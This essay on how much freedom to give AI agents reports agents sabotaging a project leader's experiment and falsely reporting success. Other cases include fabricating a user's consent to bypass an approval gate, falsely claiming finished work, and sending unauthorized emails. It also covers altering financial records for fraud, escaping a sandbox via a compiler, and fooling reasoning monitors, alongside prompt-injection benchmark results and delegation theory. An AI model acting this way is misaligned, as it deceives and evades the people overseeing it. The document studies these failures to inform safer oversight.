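### Recklessness in ordinary work

Cybersecurity exercises require aggressive behavior, so agents may overstep more often in them than elsewhere. But Anthropic has reported milder versions of the same problem in everyday use for several generations of Claude. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's finding that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorized emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquired login tokens.

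The assessment published with Mythos 5 says the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that the model recognized these actions as transgressions while taking them. If so, better information about the rules wouldn't have been enough to prevent them.

Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations for Mythos 5.1. The model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier Claude models, but was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a step that required human approval. In real use inside Anthropic, monitors found it getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses they checked.

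One of those cases shows a weakness in approval gates that rely on the agent to report the user's consent. A system required the user's explicit consent before a destructive operation. The model supplied a quotation in which the user asked it to bypass the limit on deletions, but the user had never written those words. A gate that took approval directly from the user would have caught this, and a more honest model would not have supplied the false quotation.

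An agent can also mislead people while staying within its permissions. If it can't finish a repair because a file is missing, for example, and hides this, an engineer may believe the repair is done. In the simulated investigations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier Claude models did.

### Agents that disagree with their users

Some agents overstep because they object to the task. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from several companies into the same simulated jobs and ran each model 20 times per job.

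In one job, the agent works at an AI laboratory and objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, but the project leader overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In one run, it placed a file of zeros where the training program would load it, so that the experiment appeared to run but changed nothing, and then reported success. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 made any secret change, and it did so once. Most of those 11 sometimes interfered without permission, but they told the team.

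In another job, the founder of a failing company asks the agent to help hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. All five agents could edit the same files, so these results are direct evidence that models use identical access very differently.

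These figures don't reliably rank the models. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a model with a low rate may not have been tested on the version that would make it fail. Even zero failures out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

Strong moral views don't guarantee restraint either. In some runs, GPT-5.5 recognized the fraud and used the founder's laptop to warn the investors. An agent can't undo that disclosure if it has misunderstood the accounts, though the warning might seem admirable when the fraud is real. Under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models, the agent should refuse to help in such a case and leave people to decide whether to expose someone.

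The problem extends to models that review other models. Lynch and colleagues showed Claude models records of an agent refusing instructions on moral grounds and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "noncompliant". Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that "noncompliant" labels would help train such refusals out of future models, and 3% of the time when told that the other label would do so. A stricter definition of compliance fixed most of these errors, but a company that uses a model as its policy engine should presumably still avoid telling it the consequences of each verdict.

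### Resisting a stranger's instructions

An aligned agent should also ignore instructions that an attacker plants in a webpage or file. Newer models are much better at this, at least against attacks that already exist. Gray Swan's benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. The table compares three models on this benchmark and on a second test, in which Gray Swan trained an attacking program on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards.

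| Successful prompt injections | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attacks, one attempt | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Existing attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 6.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Trained attacker, each attempt | 87% | 91% | 57% |
| Trained attacker, with a detector for planted instructions | 34% | 18% | 13% |

The existing attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. The second test is much harsher than most real attacks, since attackers can't usually practice on the exact system they want to fool. But it shows that a rate of 0.1% is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who has prepared well.

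Fable 5.1's safeguards pass requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all of the successful attacks behind the 57% figure came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, though those requests may have been easier because the safeguards had already diverted the most suspicious ones. Still, a company that approves an agent because of its model may get a different model's judgment partway through a task.

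Extra safeguards help more in some settings than in others. In a browser test with 110 scenarios, planted instructions succeeded in 2.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. When the detector was the only safeguard, the trained attacker still found a successful attack in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios.

### Behavior under test

All of these rates come from tests or monitoring, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 did more harm when it thought nothing was real, so a simulation may make it look more harmful than it would be in real use. Another model might behave well because it thinks it is being graded, and so look safer than it is.

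In 12 of its 20 runs of the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior. Models may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this when it examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1.

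A model's mistaken reasoning can mislead its monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Auto mode's classifier, which never sees the agent's reasoning, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's actions, which looked like a normal exercise.

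### Better behavior, higher risk

If an agent gets around a restriction in only 0.01% of its responses, a company that gets ten million responses a year from it will still have 1,000 such cases. Most may be harmless, but the company can't choose which systems they affect.

More capable models also find routes that nobody expected. One of Anthropic's testing partners let Fable 5.1 send code to a compiler outside its sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that made the compiler fetch files the model wasn't supposed to see. The partner then discovered that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Fable 5.1 changed nothing outside the test and didn't hide what it had done. Anthropic rates the incident as minor.

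Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but judged the overall risk to be higher than for earlier models. Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions, and people let it work with less supervision. If a new model misuses its access half as often as the old one, but its owner responds by giving it access that lets it do three times as much damage each time, the average loss rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

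In April, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rating of catastrophic risk is little help in estimating the chance that an agent will delete a customer's database. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty. Its pre-release tests hadn't shown that a model would behave as badly as Mythos 5 did.

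## How much freedom should an agent have?

A company that rewards a safer agent with more access can end up with more risk than before, so it has to decide how much to leave to the agent. People faced this problem with each other long before AI, but Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that moral philosophers had barely discussed it. On her account, trusting someone means letting them take care of something you value and leaving them some discretion about how.

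Even a simple errand can call for discretion. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts the child to do something sensible if the mailbox is sealed, such as bringing the letter home. Baier points out that this happened in Washington on one Inauguration Day, when officials sealed the mailboxes as a security precaution.

The online shop's operations agent is in much the same position. The shop bought it partly to handle nights that nobody planned for, and lets it choose among four responses to a slow checkout. By Baier's definition the shop is trusting the agent, so the shop would contradict itself if it delegated that judgment and claimed to trust nothing.

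Security engineers can reasonably reply that zero trust rejects unexamined trust, such as access that a program keeps because it passed a check last month, but still allows reliance. ASD and its partner agencies recommend giving agents trust scores that drop after unusual behavior. Baier also separates trust from reliance. Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits to tell the time, but he wouldn't have betrayed them by sleeping in one day. A company could rely on an agent's measured error rate in the same way, and use permissions and logs to limit the errors.

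Relying on an agent's record works as long as the record covers the situation. A mail carrier's habits are little help when a mailbox is sealed. When checkout fails in a new way, the shop depends on the agent to pursue roughly the shop's goals and to work out how to achieve them. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier describes these two grounds for giving someone discretion as belief in their goodwill and belief in their competence. Alignment can stand in for goodwill here because it concerns what a model chooses, whether or not the model has feelings toward anyone.

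Someone with good intentions can still be untrustworthy. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken charge of more than the parents gave him. Baier adds that the more discretion someone has, the harder it is to tell whether they have failed, and the easier it is for them to pass off carelessness or malice as an honest judgment.

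### A model of delegation

Economists have modeled this tradeoff mathematically. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the model to a 1977 work by Holmström, in which a principal delegates a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different.

Suppose the shop's agent sets the connection limit on the checkout database each night. The best limit, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 connections, on a scale where 0 means 100 and 1 means 200. The agent can work out θ from the logs, but the shop can't know it in advance. Because the agent's task is to fix checkout, it gives too little weight to the warehouse that shares the database, and it aims for θ + b. If b is 0.1, it aims ten connections too high. The shop's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

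If the agent has full freedom, its limit is always off by b, and the loss is b². If the shop instead fixes the limit at 150 every night, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The shop could also let the agent choose any limit up to a cap.

For any b up to 1/2, the best cap is 1 − b. If b is 0.1, the cap is 0.9, or 190 connections, and the agent reaches it whenever θ is above 0.8. On those nights θ averages 0.9, so the cap is the best single setting for them. A lower cap would block too many good choices, and a higher one would allow too much of the agent's bias.

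The expected loss has two parts. When θ is below 1 − 2b, the agent chooses freely and the loss is b². When θ is above that, the agent is stuck at the cap, with an error u that is equally likely to be anywhere between −b and b. Together these give

(1 − 2b)b² + ∫ u² du (from −b to b) = b² − (4/3)b³.

| Agent's bias b | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Loss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
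| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.8 | 0.0293 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.6 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.5 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of b = 0.1, the cap reduces the loss by only 13%, while halving the bias reduces the capped loss from 0.0087 to 0.0023. At b = 0.4, the cap cuts the loss by more than half, from 0.160 to 0.075. Without the cap, the shop would do better to fix the limit at 150 and ignore the agent. At b = 0.5, the best cap does no better than a fixed limit, so the shop gains nothing by giving the agent discretion.

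Limits therefore help most when the agent is badly misaligned, and better alignment reduces the loss that remains within those limits. In the model, the best cap also rises as b falls, which is a reason to loosen limits as agents become better aligned.

Holmström proved that no other set of permitted choices does better in this simple case. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991, according to Ball and Gao, that a continuous range is still best if the agent's bias doesn't change much with the situation. If the bias changes a lot, the principal should offer just two choices. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions for a range to be best, which hold when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned. An agent with erratic preferences might therefore need a short menu of approved actions instead of a range.

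### Where the model breaks down

Applying this to AI agents is only an illustration, because nobody can measure b for a real agent and most of its choices don't lie along a single line.

Squared error also leaves out catastrophes. Suppose that any limit above 190 connections has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the shared database, a loss of 100 on the model's scale, and that the agent doesn't know this. With full freedom and b = 0.1, the agent goes above 190 on 20% of nights, which adds 0.02 to the expected loss (0.2 × 0.001 × 100) and brings it to 0.03. With the cap, the expected loss stays at 0.0087, so the reduction from the cap is now 16 times as large as before. Halving the bias without a cap would leave an expected loss of 0.0175, about twice that of the original agent with the cap.

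The risk of a rare disaster therefore greatly strengthens the case for a hard limit, provided the shop knows where the danger is. If the database could also fail at 130 connections under some unusual load, the cap wouldn't prevent that failure.

Some companies will soon be able to prove that their limits hold. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service that Amazon's cloud business released in preview on December 1. Customers write rules for an agent, and the service uses mathematical logic to verify that the agent can't break them. The proof covers every case, not just the ones someone thought to test. In the model, Greenlight could guarantee that the agent never exceeds the cap, but someone would still have to choose the cap.

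A company also has to set limits without knowing the agent's bias. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The best single cap is 1 − √E[b²], or about 0.71, which is stricter than the 0.75 cap based on the average bias. Large biases cause disproportionately large losses, so uncertainty is a reason for tighter limits. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a principal sufficiently averse to large losses should give all agents the same cap, whatever the mix of preferences among them.

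A model upgrade can also change an agent's bias suddenly. If an upgrade raises b from 0.1 to 0.4 and the shop keeps its cap of 0.9, the expected loss rises to about 0.102, which is worse than giving the agent no discretion. The replays and simulations of Claude's intrusions suggest that models can differ greatly and that the newer one is not always better.

The model also doesn't hold for attackers, who can choose the direction of the error. A cap guards against an agent that sets the limit too high. Someone who hijacks the agent could still set it to 100 every night, which the cap allows, causing an average loss of 0.333. The shop would also need a minimum for the limit, and a minimum and a maximum for everything else the agent can change.

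The agent may also be wrong about θ. An unbiased agent whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 gives the shop an average loss of 0.04, the same as an accurate agent with a bias of 0.2 and no cap. The basic model, in which the agent knows θ, leaves out this competence half of Baier's account.

Ball and Gao drop that assumption and study an agent who must make an effort to learn θ. An agent with little control over the decision has little to gain from learning more, so tight limits can lead to a less informed choice. If the agent is only slightly biased, the best rule sets a cap and also bans whatever the agent would choose without investigating. It's unclear whether an AI agent would respond to such incentives as a manager would, though training that rewards finishing quickly could plausibly discourage it from investigating.

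### Four questions about an agent

When Anthropic's security team reviews a proposed agent, it asks what untrusted content the agent reads, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how much damage it could do if it is misaligned, and what the company will be able to observe. Clinton recommends these questions to other companies. The answers should determine the conditions for approving the agent.

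The shop's operations agent reads logs that may contain text written by outsiders, and it restarts services and changes settings under its own service account. At worst, it could bring down the shared database or erase paid orders. If the shop logs every tool call to its security monitoring system, staff could notice an unusual change within minutes, but perhaps not in time to prevent damage.

These questions cover much of what the delegation model leaves out. The first is whether an attacker could control the agent's choices, and the third concerns the worst case instead of the average. The answer to the fourth affects how quickly the company can learn that its agent is biased.

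None of the four questions is about how good the agent's judgment is. The third assumes that the agent is misaligned and concerns what would follow, just as zero trust assumes a breach. This approach makes sense for setting limits, since a company can count an agent's permissions much more easily than it can measure its judgment. But the answers would be the same for two models with the same access, even if one misused it ten times as often.

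Clinton also goes too far in saying that an agent reading no untrusted content has almost no agent-specific risk and that companies should approve it quickly. Even if the shop removed every word written by a stranger from its logs, the agent could still erase 300 orders with a badly judged restart.

### Probation for a new agent

A company can learn more about an agent's judgment by giving it freedom gradually, as in the probation period that AWS recommends. Clinton's team starts with a small group of users, watches the records, and then expands access. ASD's guidance calls for "graduated autonomy", which means widening or revoking an agent's access based on continuous evaluation.

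Within a year, Anthropic went from ruling out any access that would let Claude take down an internal service to granting such access routinely. Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result, and that the benefits of using capable agents have grown large enough to justify some risk.

That pressure could also lead a company to expand access faster than the evidence supports. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, warns that organizations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. It assigns each delegated task an autonomy tier and keeps a register of the reasons for that tier and the agent's past performance. Reviewers track error rates and how often they accept bad work, and those figures inform decisions about when to change the tier. Moving a task back to a person should be routine and carry no stigma.

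A trial is best at catching common mistakes. If an agent completes 500 tasks without a serious error, its true error rate is probably below 0.6%, as long as later tasks resemble those in the trial. But an agent that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of completing the same trial without one. If the company then gives it 1,000 tasks a day, it should expect a disaster about every ten days. The trial would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of revealing one, so hard limits have to cover the rare disasters that a trial is likely to miss.

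The comparison with a new employee has another weakness. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that scientists know their decisions can affect their own future, which steadies their behavior before anything goes wrong. When an AI system makes a bad decision, people investigate, change its permissions or replace the model, but these responses all come from outside the system. Training the next version to behave better may work very well, but it doesn't give the current agent the reason for caution that an employee on probation has.

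An employee also stays roughly the same person after probation, but a company can replace an agent's model in an afternoon. A sensible policy would treat a major upgrade as a new hire and move the agent back to a lower tier until the new model has its own record. If new models arrive every few months, few companies will want to do that each time, but they could replay recorded tasks with the new model first.

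### Actions that can't be undone

How much freedom an agent should have also depends on whether someone can reverse its mistakes. Suppose that waking the shop's engineer costs $2,000 in lost sales, and that the engineer always finds the right repair. If the agent acts alone and gets it wrong with probability p, the expected loss is p times the cost of the mistake. The agent should therefore act alone only if

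p < (cost of waiting) / (cost of a mistake).

If someone can undo a mistake for $5,000, the agent should go ahead as long as it is wrong less than 40% of the time. If a mistake is permanent and costs $100,000, the agent should go ahead only if it is wrong less than 2% of the time. The same agent could easily be reliable enough for the first decision but not the second.

ASD recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval where an error would have serious consequences. Examples of such actions include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. ASD suggests having several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and having a person approve it as well when they are high. It also recommends holding requests to delete logs until someone has reviewed them, because an agent that can erase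 its own records could hide a mistake.

A command is hard to classify in advance when its effects depend on the situation, as they did with Monday's harmless restart and Thursday's costly one. If every restart needs approval, the shop loses $2,000 each time. If none does, and one in 50 goes like Thursday's and loses $100,000, the average loss is also $2,000 per restart. The agencies would presumably still choose approval, since they tell organizations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

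A better option for the shop is to make the restart reversible. Its engineers could have the checkout service save unfinished orders to disk every few seconds, so that a restart loses almost nothing. Similarly, a company can keep deleted files for 30 days, delay outgoing payments by an hour, or copy a database before an agent changes it. Each measure gives the agent more freedom at the same level of risk, without anyone having to predict which action it will choose.

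Someone still has to notice a mistake in time to reverse it, and some effects can't be reversed. A company can't make a stranger forget a leaked customer list, and if an agent emails a false accusation, a later apology may not repair the damage.

### Decisions that stay with people

Some decisions may belong with people however well an agent performs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries and a way to establish trust. The agent with the most freedom on the paper's scale can pursue any goals it likes without permission. Such an agent would have to make moral decisions. According to the paper, people are unlikely ever to allow this because current agents make moral decisions so poorly.

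The objection that agents have poor moral judgment could weaken, and eventually disappear, as models improve. A stronger argument is that some decisions need a person who can answer for them. Clinton says that only people with the authority to accept a risk can deliberately accept it. An agent could estimate the harm from a data leak more accurately than any executive and still be the wrong one to decide whether the shop should tell its customers. If the decision turns out to be wrong, the customers can demand an explanation from the executive, sue the company or take their business elsewhere, while the agent has nothing to lose.

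The list of reserved decisions needs to be short, though. Wheatley notes that many users feel constant approvals defeat the purpose of automation, and in Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were formally in charge of each one. A person who signs off on 200 decisions a day is responsible for decisions they didn't really make. The guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released with ASD and other partners on May 1 is much stricter than a short list, limiting agents to low-risk tasks for now.

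ASD's guidance also says that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. This is sound, because an agent that misjudges a repair may also misjudge whether to ask for approval. But the guidance also calls for agents to stop and call a person "in uncertain scenarios", and nobody can list those in advance. If restarts aren't on the shop's list of actions that need approval, the agent will wake the engineer on Thursday only if it looks for unsaved orders and realizes that they matter.
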